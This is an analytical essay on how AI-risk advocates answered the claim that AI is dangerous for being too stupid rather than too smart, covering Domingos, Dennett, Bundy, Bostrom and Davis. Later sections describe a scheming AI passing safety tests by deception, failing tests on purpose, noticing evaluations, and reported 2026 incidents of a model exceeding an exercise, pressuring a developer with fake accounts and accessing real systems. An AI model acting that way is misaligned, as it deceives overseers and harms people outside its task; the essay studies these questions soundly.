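# How AI-risk advocates answered the claim that AI is "too stupid, not too smart" before 2020

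## The claim that AI is too stupid, not too smart

The "too stupid" claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough for the trust people place in it, not because it may become too intelligent. From late 2014, several computer scientists, a philosopher and an economist argued for this claim or something close to it. They were answering AI-risk advocates, people who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that work to prevent this should start early.

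The advocates' main text was *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, explained that the definition requires this breadth because computers have long beaten people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings in public during 2014, but many researchers thought the alarm was misplaced.

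### Who made the claim, and in what words

The best-known version of this claim comes from Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, whose popular book *The Master Algorithm* came out in September 2015. As quoted in *A world ruled by robots?* (Kwang, 2018), Domingos says the usual fear is of computers becoming so clever that they seize control of the world. In his view, "the real problem is that they are too stupid", and they already run it.

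Domingos made the claim before the book appeared. In April 2015, the University of Washington's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of artificial intelligence* (2015) said that stupidity was the problem "at this stage", a qualifier missing from the 2018 version. The qualifier is outside the quotation marks, so it may be the university's wording and not his. It limits the claim to the software of 2015, whereas the 2018 version reads as a verdict on AI in general. The article also grants that computers might misinterpret people's directions, and that "strong" AI, meaning a machine with multipurpose intelligence, would need safeguards, though it describes such a machine as a long way off.

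Two similar statements come from Edge, an online magazine that asked its contributors in January 2015 what they thought about machines that think. Bensinger (2015), in *What to think about machines that think*, counted nearly 200 answers. In one of them, *The Singularity*, the Tufts University philosopher Dennett (2015) warned that people were about to hand control of their affairs to "artificial agents that can't think". Each step makes sense locally, he wrote. Nobody does large sums on paper when a calculator is faster, and once a diagnostic program beats the human experts, a doctor who defies it invites a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with the handover as long as people kept their own skills and did not delude themselves about the machines. He doubted that they would avoid the delusion, since people have credited programs with too much understanding ever since Joseph Weizenbaum's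 early chatbot ELIZA.

Dennett's last sentence exists in two versions. In the version Bownds (2015) copied onto his blog that March, the real danger is "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". In Edge's other copy of *The Singularity*, the machines are "basically clueless in almost all regards". The extra words matter because a machine that is clueless in almost all regards may still be formidable in one area.

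The most careful of the three answers is *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. It describes an algorithm that studies millions of past applications for small consumer loans and finds the patterns in those that turned out well. The algorithm does this better than people could, but it has "a narrow comfort zone". It performs badly when given a few thousand loans to complex businesses, because its strength came from a huge number of near-identical cases. If an executive asks whether a rule that works in the United Kingdom will also work in Brazil, nobody has a good answer. Kleinberg and Mullainathan conclude that people "may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence", but must first worry about machines in charge of decisions they "don't have the intelligence to make". Bostrom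 could have accepted that order of priority without giving up any part of his argument.

The computer scientist Lanier (2014) gave an earlier version of the claim in *The Myth Of AI*, telling Edge in November 2014 that the biggest threat from AI probably came from its "not actually existing". He said that people defer to recommendation engines that nobody can check, resulting in "a mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet". Alan Bundy's *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) is an essay about the contrast between "too smart" and "too dumb" machines. The framing has later been applied to chatbots. In Pomona College's interview *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Smith says the danger is that "we think they are smarter than us".

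### Five claims in one sentence

The slogan packs together five claims that need separate evidence:

1. Present systems do harm because they are brittle and people overtrust them.
2. This, and not excessive intelligence, is the danger.
3. More intelligence would make the systems safer.
4. Very capable AI is remote.
5. Worry about very capable AI distracts people from present harm.

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail badly on cases unlike those its makers built or trained it for. Overtrust means giving a system more authority than its abilities justify. The bank that let the loan algorithm run unchecked in Brazil would be overtrusting a brittle system.

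None of the three statements of 2015 contains all five claims. Domingos comes closest, since he called stupidity the real problem and thought the remedy was to make machines more competent, and the article on his views described strong AI as far off. Dennett explicitly made the charge of distraction, but he gave no date for very capable AI and can hardly have believed that more intelligence always makes machines safer. The loss of skills he worried about gets worse as machines improve, because people rely most on tools that seldom fail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan opened by remarking that algorithms become harder to understand as they get smarter, which is a reason to doubt that intelligence alone makes them safe.

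The first claim had the most support, but one contributor to Edge was more disturbed by the opposite error of refusing to let computers do jobs that simple models do demonstrably better than humans.

The first claim proves little about the others, as a hypothetical hospital case shows. Suppose a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays was trained on adults, but the night staff use it on infants. The program is brittle, so it misses cases. The doctors trust it too much and send sick children home, and the children are harmed.

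The other four claims could all still be false. A laboratory elsewhere may be building a machine intelligent enough to be a danger of its own, and may finish it within ten years. The hospital may also buy a much better program, which reads infants' X-rays without error and predicts the course of an illness, and the managers may set it to reduce the share of patients who return within thirty days. More intelligence would then make things worse, because the better the program predicts who will return, the better it can steer those patients towards other hospitals, where they no longer count towards that share. The people studying the laboratory's machine may also draw on different money and skills from the people who audit X-ray software, in which case their work does not distract from the hospital's problems.

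A sceptic who gives more examples of foolish software strengthens only the first claim. To support "and not excessive intelligence", the sceptic must also argue either that intelligence brings safety or that very capable AI is remote. Remoteness supports that conclusion only if early preparation is useless or can wait. An advocate gains nothing by agreeing that today's software is often foolish and then changing the subject.

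### The advocates and their writings by 2015

The advocates were a small group with a few institutions. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, employed Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its advisers included the computer scientists Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. All four appeared alongside the sceptics in the collection of answers to the Edge question. Musk was the best-known ally outside research. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction adapted from Bostrom's book, quotes him calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat".

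Before Bostrom's book, the literature was thin. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, described the earlier work as mostly conference papers, such as Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), along with edited volumes and journalists' books. Yudkowsky also published a long paper on AI and global risk in 2008. It reached the mainstream early, since the 2009 edition of Russell's own standard textbook cited it, as readers pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*.

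Bostrom's case rests on two theses, which Brundage sets out. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal; Brundage's example is an agent as clever as Einstein that wants only to count blades of grass. Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Together, they imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would threaten anyone who holds resources it could use. Neither thesis depends on how good AI was in 2015, so Brundage complained that articles "debunking" Musk by listing the limits of present AI missed the point of Bostrom's book, which was that safety might take so long to work out that research should begin decades ahead.

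Brundage also recorded better objections than those articles had offered. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any single project could outpace the rest of the world, since innovation is spread across many places. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought that growing complexity might one day stop machine intelligence from advancing.

### Two replies

The simplest reply is that both dangers can be real. MIRI took this position early, in a footnote to *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), a response to the discussion of Lanier's essay. The footnote cites the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital "faster than any human could react". The harm came from an existing system that its owners trusted too far, and MIRI offered the case as evidence for its own side.

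MIRI also largely accepted that human-level AI was remote. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, the median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. MIRI's writer said that he and Bostrom would put more weight on later years than those scientists did. MIRI still argued for starting early, because the safety problem looked harder than managing climate change and seemed to need several decades of preparation. Russell argued similarly in a set of slides, conceding that few researchers thought superintelligence imminent but adding that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict. If these advocates were right about the difficulty, showing that human-level AI was forty years away would not refute them.

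The reply that both dangers are real refutes the claim that the danger is AI's stupidity, not its intelligence. It is a much weaker answer to Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who asked only which danger should come first. Answering them requires an argument about how people should divide money and attention between the two.

The other reply goes deeper. It holds that "stupid or smart" is a false dichotomy, because a machine can be competent at the wrong thing. Russell gave the argument in his own answer to the 2015 Edge question. Most AI research, he explained, aims at machines that maximise expected utility. Such a machine scores each action *a* by the formula

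EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*)

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over the possible results *s*. P(*s* | *a*) is the machine's estimate of how likely a result is if it takes the action, and U(*s*) is the value that its utility function gives to that result. The utility function is one kind of objective, the quantity or goal that people build or train a system to pursue. Greater intelligence means a more accurate P and a more thorough search through the possible actions. It leaves U as people wrote it.

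Russell therefore argued that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". His example, already well known, is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It may invent incredible technologies while turning all the matter it can reach into paper clips, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb". Russell thus applied the sceptics' charge of stupidity to the machine's objective rather than its abilities. This fault is called misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its designers or users want. The hospital's second program was misaligned, and more accurate predictions would not have fixed that.

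The argument counters the claim that more intelligence would make the systems safer, and it also answers a point that Domingos made later. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* (Scientific American, 2018), he reassured readers that AI systems have "no will of their own" and follow goals that people program, with a good deal of flexibility in how they reach them. The advocates' argument requires only programmed goals and that flexibility, not a will. In MIRI's illustration, a very capable machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to turn every available resource into computing power and to remove anyone who might switch it off.

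The reply has weaknesses. Some failures do come from a lack of ability, even if misalignment is also a problem. The X-ray program failed this way, and a better one would have found the pneumonia. Russell admitted that researchers did not yet understand the extent to which greater capability magnifies a small error in the objective, and much of the danger depends on this. MIRI raised the objection that a truly intelligent machine would realise what people had meant, but did so in a parenthesis and referred readers to chapter 8 of Bostrom's book for the answer. Russell later centred *Human Compatible* (2019) on the problem of the wrong objective, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disputed the view of intelligence behind it.

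By 2026, writers were describing the same machines as both smart and stupid. In *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess*, an essay on current language models, Kingsbury (2026) follows a section headed "Models are Smart" with one headed "Models are Idiots".

### What counts as an answer

The strongest version of an argument is the one that is hardest to answer, and writers can find it by looking for the premise the conclusion depends on. Writers who engage with it quote their opponent accurately and keep the qualifiers, answer that premise rather than an easier one, and say what evidence would change their minds.

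Dennett represents the advocates fairly accurately. He quotes none of them, but he states their best practical argument in a form they would recognise: even if the event is a thousand years off, "isn't it prudent to start planning now"? He responds that the alarm distracts people from a nearer disaster. That would justify his conclusion if planning for the event hindered efforts to prevent the nearer disaster, but he gives no evidence that it does.

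In its 2014 response, MIRI quoted the physicist Lee Smolin, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the writer Kevin Kelly at length and answered their claims about timelines, motives and self-protection. It did not mention Mullainathan, though Edge listed him as a participant in the same conversation. Neither Dennett nor MIRI named any evidence that would change their minds.

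## Bundy's "too dumb" essay of 2017 and the answers to it

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, gave the fullest scholarly statement of the "too stupid" framing in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, published in February 2017 in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. Bundy argues that any threat from AI comes from machines that are "too dumb", which endanger individual people but not humanity, and that worrying about very smart machines distracts people from this danger. He never says outright that more intelligence would make machines safer, though his remedy suggests it.

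### Bundy's case

Bundy argues against the singularity, the supposed moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had put it at around 2045 by extrapolating the growth of computing speed and memory. Bundy answers that faster hardware does not supply the new algorithms and concepts that AI needs. He also objects that such forecasts treat intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, on which every species has a place and machines climb steadily. He follows the AI researcher Aaron Sloman in treating intelligence as a space with many dimensions. A machine can be far ahead of people in one dimension and have no ability in the others, so there is no single moment of overtaking.

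Bundy gives four examples of systems that each excelled at one task. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing except play chess, and a person had to move the pieces for it. The self-driving car Boss won a 2007 contest for driverless vehicles, IBM's Watson won a television quiz, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. None of them could do what the others did. Engineers could connect such systems to a "Big Switch" that sends each task to the right one, but Bundy says that most researchers think this inadequate, because people combine several mental processes on a single task. He does not rule out general intelligence, but he has lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

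Bundy argued that the present danger comes from how people interpret AI's successes. A person who plays Go at world level is probably clever in other ways too, but people wrongly make the same inference about programs. They then use a diagnosis system on a disease it does not cover, or trust a self-driving car in a situation its makers did not foresee. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had described the same problem with their loan algorithm. Bundy proposed that designers should have a duty to give AI systems an internal model of their own scope, so that they can detect when a case falls outside it and warn the user. He also wanted systems to explain their reasoning, and both the explanations and the warnings to keep pace as the systems improve themselves.

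Bundy claims that dumb machines do not threaten humanity unless people let them fire weapons of mass destruction. In 1983 Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and lasers would destroy the missiles on their way up. The system would have had only seconds to act, so nobody could have checked its decision. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started a nuclear war. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but with those systems a person still decided whether to retaliate. Bundy and colleagues from Edinburgh met scientists from Britain's Ministry of Defence, who admitted that they agreed.

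The exception weakens the essay more than Bundy acknowledges. The missile system and the diagnosis program are dumb in the same way, since each meets a case its makers did not foresee. The missile system starts a war and the diagnosis program kills a patient because people gave them different amounts of power. This supports Bundy against anyone who believes that only a brilliant machine could cause a catastrophe. But it removes his reason for saying that dumb machines endanger only individuals, a claim he still makes without qualification in his abstract.

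### The list by Dietterich and Horvitz

For support, Bundy cited an earlier article in the same magazine, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, by the computer scientists Dietterich and Horvitz (2015). The article played down the fears of Hawking and others but described five classes of risk from AI. Bundy called this an apparent paradox and resolved it by saying that all the threats it identified came from AI "being too dumb, not too smart", though that is true of only some of the five classes.

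Their first class is bugs. Some are programming errors, which a very capable system can contain as easily as a crude one. But Dietterich and Horvitz also include failures on surprising or confusing inputs, the brittleness Bundy complains of. They propose a similar remedy, a monitoring layer that raises an alarm when the system departs from its designers' intentions.

Cyberattacks fit Bundy's "too dumb" argument less well. An adversary who tampers with a system's training data, or with the trade-offs in its utility function, gets a machine that serves the adversary's goals, and a more capable machine would serve them better. A lack of intelligence does not cause such an attack, though more intelligence might help a system notice the tampering.

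The third class is named after the Sorcerer's Apprentice. A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 miles an hour with no regard for pedestrians. Bundy can say that the car was too dumb to understand what the passenger meant, and Dietterich and Horvitz do want AI systems to reason about what people intend. However, a car that understood the passenger perfectly would drive the same way if its only objective were to minimize travel time. Davis and Bensinger disagreed about whether a machine that understands people will also behave well, and Bundy's claim about this class of risk depends on the answer. Dietterich and Horvitz also remark that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the same theme. If Bundy calls the airport car too dumb, he also has to call the machines in those stories too dumb, including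 the ones Hawking feared.

The fourth class, shared autonomy, covers systems that pass control back and forth between a person and a machine. Airline accidents have happened because pilots misunderstood the situation when they took over from the autopilot. The pilots would have stayed alert with a much worse autopilot and would never have needed to take over from a perfect one. The risk is greatest when a machine is good enough that people stop watching it but still needs them to take over, so Bundy is partly right.

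Bundy is wrong about the last class, the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth. Dietterich and Horvitz attribute it to "increasingly competent automation", and machines have to be good at people's jobs to take them over. Bundy himself predicts large gains in productivity when he discusses employment.

Dietterich and Horvitz dealt with loss of control separately from the five classes. They doubted that an AI system could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever smarter versions of itself, because computational complexity limits what algorithms for learning and reasoning can do, though they allowed that self-design might bring significant jumps in ability. They also made the same point that Bundy made about missile defence, noting that an autonomous system with access to large weapons, financial markets or equipment for synthesising biologically active molecules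 "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

But Dietterich and Horvitz also asked computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risk to be very small and distant, and called for deeper study of superintelligence. The five classes were additional near-term problems that they thought more urgent, so even if Bundy had been right about all five, he would have shown nothing about loss of control. He correctly reports that Dietterich and Horvitz thought it unlikely, but leaves out that they wanted people to study it anyway and saw no conflict between that study and work on the nearer risks.

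### Two letters to the magazine

In an exchange with Bundy printed in the magazine, Myriam Abramson, a reader in Arlington, Virginia, objected that four systems could not represent the whole field. She wrote that deep learning had brought computer vision and speech recognition to levels comparable with people's, and that it powered surveillance systems and home assistants. She added that DeepMind had built a game-playing program that saw the board and moved the pieces itself. She could imagine general intelligence spreading through communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices in the near future. She concluded that smart machines do threaten humanity indirectly, but did not say how.

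Bundy replied that she had missed his point. He said AI systems were narrow because nobody knew how to build a general one, not merely because their designers had chosen to make them narrow. He took her letter as an example of the error he had warned about, in which people see spectacular success in one area and expect it everywhere.

On the evidence available in 2017, Bundy had the stronger case. Abramson's new examples were mostly further narrow systems, and they do not show that a general one was near. But Bundy did not address her logical point that the narrowness of four existing programs does not show what a broader machine would do. If he can dismiss each new success as a temptation to extrapolate, he also needs to say what kind of success would count as real progress towards general intelligence, and he did not. He repeated that the danger was to humans and not to humanity, again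 without mentioning missiles.

A second letter argued that AI might be one conceptual breakthrough away from general intelligence. It also answered a companion essay printed directly after Bundy's. *AI Dangers* (Dubhashi and Lappin, 2017) argued that superintelligence was exceedingly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The letter's argument suits Bundy's case better than Abramson's did. Bundy inferred from a series of disappointments that the next cycle would disappoint too, but that record is a poor guide if progress depends on rare ideas, because the years before a breakthrough look like the years before another failure. Dubhashi and Lappin themselves pointed out that progress comes in "irregular, and often unanticipated spurts", to show that AI was not improving exponentially. If progress is that hard to anticipate, their estimate that superintelligence is exceedingly unlikely deserves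 less confidence than they gave it.

The possibility of a breakthrough does not make one probable, though, and Bundy could fairly have asked for some sign that one was coming. The letters disputed how narrow AI was and how long it would remain so, but neither addressed his main contrast by giving a reason to think that a more intelligent machine would be more dangerous than a stupid one.

### How narrow the machines stayed

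Bundy forecast that automation would arrive as many specialised systems, each with one narrow task, while people coordinated them and handled the cases the systems could not. He wrote that the areas in which machines were dumb would shrink but not disappear.

The part about specialised systems is out of date, since a single general-purpose language model now does many unrelated jobs. The part about unevenness has held up well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the subtitle "The jagged frontier", a common name for this mixture of strong and weak abilities. In October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed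 at 75% of the coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

The evaluation group METR (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. Yet it sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research problem.

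These results support Bundy's advice more than his reassurance. In 2017 anybody could see that chess and driving were different jobs. A manager who watches an agent supervise training runs competently has much less reason to suspect that it will fail at the code for running the same model. This makes overtrust an easier mistake, and a system that warned of its own limits would be more useful. But the success rate on the longer tasks doubled in seven months, which a sceptic who relied on past cycles of hype would not have predicted.

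Bundy's many-dimensional picture of intelligence is a good argument against a single moment when machines overtake humans, but a weak one against danger, because only some of the dimensions affect whether a machine could take control. Bostrom listed six in his book: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and earning money. A machine with great ability in a few of these could be dangerous even if it could not drive a car.

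### Bostrom's answer, already in print

Chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the argument that both letters lacked. Bostrom wrote before Bundy, so he addresses a premise behind the slogan rather than the slogan itself. The premise is that smarter machines are safer, and he begins by granting the evidence for it. Bundy does not cite the book. His references for the fear of smart machines include a BBC report on Hawking, a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, and books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Kevin Warwick. He could easily have found Bostrom's book, since it is the first reference in the article by Dietterich and Horvitz, and Dubhashi and Lappin discussed it in the magazine article published alongside his.

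Bostrom tells the argument as a story about the coming decades:

1. AI systems take over more and more of the work of running cars, trains, household robots and military vehicles. They mostly work well, but now and then a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires on civilians.
2. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement by the machines. Engineers respond by building smarter systems with more common sense.
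3. Accidents become rarer. People conclude, from sound statistics, that the smarter an AI system is, the safer it is.
4. A research team develops a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment in which it can do no damage. It behaves well, and behaves better as it becomes more intelligent.
5. The team releases it. But the machine has a goal that its makers did not intend, and it had worked out that good behaviour was the way to get released. When it is strong enough that people can no longer stop it, it pursues that goal openly.

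Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. He argued that weak machines become safer as they get smarter, but that beyond some point more intelligence makes them more dangerous, and a policy that has worked for decades suddenly fails. Anyone who gave a warning just before that point would struggle to persuade others, because earlier alarms would have proved false, large industries would have money at stake, and all the data so far would show smarter machines being safer.

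Russell's formula for expected utility shows where the lesson goes wrong. The truck crashed because its P, the estimate of what would happen, was poor. People can improve P thousands of times and learn almost nothing about U, the value the machine places on each result. If a machine has a bad U and a poor P, its blunders reveal the problem. If its P is excellent, it can also predict what its makers would do if they found out about its U.

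Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that their new machine has a harmful goal. They run a safety test that a well-meaning machine passes 95% of the time and a harmful but clumsy one passes 20% of the time. If the machine passes, the probability that it is harmful falls to about 2%. Now suppose a harmful machine would recognise the test and behave as a well-meaning one would. It would also pass 95% of the time, so the engineers would learn nothing from a pass, and the probability would stay at 10%.

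The machine's goal need not change at any point. Suppose that successful defiance is worth V to it, continued cooperation is worth C, and failed defiance is worth nothing because its makers shut it down. If *p* is its chance of success, it defies them when

*p* × V > C

With V at 100 and C at 20, the AI cooperates when its chance of success is 19% and defies its makers when the chance reaches 21%. Outside observers would see it cooperate steadily until then.

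Bostrom also tells a version of the story without deceit. A machine has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the only method it can find is to be useful and pleasant. Later it becomes clever enough to discover that it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its early good behaviour was sincere but did not predict what it would do later.

### What the turn assumes, and objections to it

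The deceitful version assumes a lot. The machine must have a harmful goal that survives its training, and it must care about the distant future, since a machine that cared only about its present task would gain nothing by waiting. It must understand that people are testing it and what they will do if it fails. It must also become strong enough to defeat them. Hanson doubted that any one project could outpace the rest of the world, which is a reason to question this last assumption.

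The most serious objection, it seems to me, is that AI systems would be bad at deceiving people before they became good at it. A system of middling ability would try it and get caught, which would give its makers a warning that they don't get in Bostrom's story.

The strength of this argument depends on how the makers respond to the warning. If they train the model until the visible lies stop, they may have removed the harmful goal or taught the model to hide it better, and the two outcomes look alike from outside.

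Another complaint is that Bostrom's argument cannot be refuted, because it treats good behaviour as no evidence of good goals. Dubhashi and Lappin made a similar objection, writing that the case for existential risk rests largely on "mere logical possibility". But the argument discounts only behaviour in tests that the machine can recognise. Researchers can still watch a model when it cannot tell it is being watched, examine its internal workings, or measure whether it has the abilities needed to deceive them. If many such checks found that it behaved the same whether or not it could tell it was being watched, that would count against Bostrom's argument.

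Bostrom also pictures a machine that has its goal first and becomes intelligent later. Developers of language models do not write a goal down. Training shapes a model's abilities and conduct at the same time, so the two might improve together. That is some reason for hope, although training that rewards whatever people approve of also rewards the appearance of good conduct. Russell later proposed dropping the fixed goal and building machines that remain uncertain of their objective.

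The argument works best against Bundy's remedy, which was to have machines report their own limits. Those reports help only if they are honest, and Bostrom pointed out that a scheming machine might fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities. The argument does not refute Bundy's forecast, because if machines had stayed as narrow as Deep Blue, no team would have reached the fourth step of Bostrom's story.

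### Limited ability as a safeguard

By 2026 AI companies were publishing formal assessments of this danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a long section on misalignment, and the first of its eight main claims is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists as limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Bostrom's story requires both. Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

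Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) at METR then reviewed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

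Bundy held that machines are dangerous because they are not intelligent enough, whereas the reviewers thought that a lack of ability kept the risk of catastrophe low. These views are hard to reconcile, though both can be true of different harms, since a weak model may ruin someone's software and still be unable to escape human control. But if limited ability is the main protection, each more capable model weakens it.

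The review is modest evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers concluded only that the report could not confidently rule out harmful goals in the models, not that the models had such goals. METR drew on much more private data for a second assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

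Less than catastrophic machines have also been caught misbehaving, as the objection about clumsy liars predicts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

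Bundy could say that the model failed to recognise the limits of its task, and that would fairly describe part of what went wrong, but a stupid program could not have run the fake accounts. The episode resembles the example of the car on the way to the airport, except that the model carried out its instruction with much more skill.

Four other incidents fit Bundy's argument better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained such incidents better than misaligned goals did, but later walked the letter back, according to a critic whose list of complaints appears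 in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI tested them, but the two organisations disagree about why. Better training may have fixed the fault, or the models may notice when someone is evaluating them. If they do notice, the tests are weaker evidence, as in Bostrom's sandbox, even if the models have no plan to turn on anyone.

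## Davis and Bensinger on whether common sense makes a machine safe

Bundy implied that smarter machines would be safer but gave no reason to think so. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already given one in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book that the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published in 2015. He argued that a machine able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and that people could then get it to follow that morality. Rob Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* on 6 February 2015. They were arguing about one premise behind the "too stupid" slogan, that more intelligence makes a machine safer, though neither used the slogan itself.

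### Davis's case that ethics is easy

Bostrom thought that giving a machine good values would be extremely hard. He wrote that a programmer must eventually define moral terms in machine operations and memory addresses, and he compared the job with computer vision, which had turned out to be very difficult. Davis thought the comparison supported the opposite view, because Bostrom was already assuming that researchers would solve vision along with the rest of intelligence. In the 1960s, opponents of AI had asked how anyone could get intelligence out of a machine that only manipulates registers. On Davis's view, anyone who thinks that question has an answer should expect the same question about ethics to have one too.

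Davis then took up Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would be enormously skilled at manipulating people. He argued that a machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at this, so a skilled manipulator would need to understand well what people consider moral. Given that understanding, he wrote, it is "hard to see what is the technical difficulty" in getting the machine to behave accordingly.

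Davis claimed that engineers could put a machine's understanding of morality to use, not that this understanding would make the machine moral. The master manipulator he describes understands morality and exploits it, as a con man does.

Davis also suggested that the programmers choose a set of admirable people, all dead, whose biographies the machine has read, and tell it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds. Davis meant the rule only to stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving people, not to serve as moral philosophy or a guide to everyday decisions. He admitted that it could not work until machines had a very powerful understanding of the world.

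Davis distrusted Bostrom's hope for a machine that would find a better morality than the human one, because such a machine might decide that humans are vermin and that a worthier species should replace them. He said he would feel safer with a superintelligence that kept to the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

Davis still wanted precautions. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to run power grids and nuclear weapons, and he wanted robots with any tendency towards self-preservation to carry an off switch they could not reach, perhaps one that set off a small grenade. He had no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, a stricter policy than anything MIRI asked for in its reply.

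### Bensinger's answer

Bensinger called Davis's review one of the more substantive critiques of MIRI's assumptions that he had seen. He complained that it overstated the claims of Bostrom, who never called general intelligence easy to build or said a superintelligence would be omnipotent.

On ethics, Bensinger's central objection was that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them. That is true, but Davis had not claimed otherwise. He had asked what would stop engineers from using the machine's understanding once it existed.

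Bensinger had a better argument, about the order in which engineers have to do the work. Suppose they want a machine to do what Gandhi would want. If they write that goal before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, and they will probably get something wrong. If they wait until the machine knows what the words mean, it already has goals of some kind, and they can't trust what it tells them about Gandhi's wishes unless they made it honest beforehand. Either way, they have to solve part of the safety problem before the machine has the understanding that Davis was counting on.

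This argument answers Davis's strongest claim, but it assumes that engineers must set a machine's goals before it understands much, or that they cannot easily change those goals later. In 2015 nobody knew whether that would be true.

Bensinger also argued that Davis's comparison with vision was misleading. Engineers notice when a robot with poor eyesight walks into doors, and the fault makes it worse at almost everything until they fix it, whereas slightly wrong values would not stop a robot from getting through a door. People also disagree about ethics much more than about what is in a photograph, so engineers have no agreed score to improve. Builders could leave vision for an intelligent but blind machine to solve, but they could not safely delegate ethics to a machine they had no reason to trust. Researchers might therefore finish everything else before ethics, even if ethics were the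 easier problem.

The point about disagreement barely weakens Davis's argument, because he wanted only a minimum standard. Philosophers disagree about a great deal, but almost all of them agree that exterminating the human race would be wrong, and engineers could grade a machine on such cases almost as easily as on photographs. The point about eyesight is stronger, because an exam can show whether a machine knows the right answer but poorly predicts what the machine will do when it has something to gain from the wrong one.

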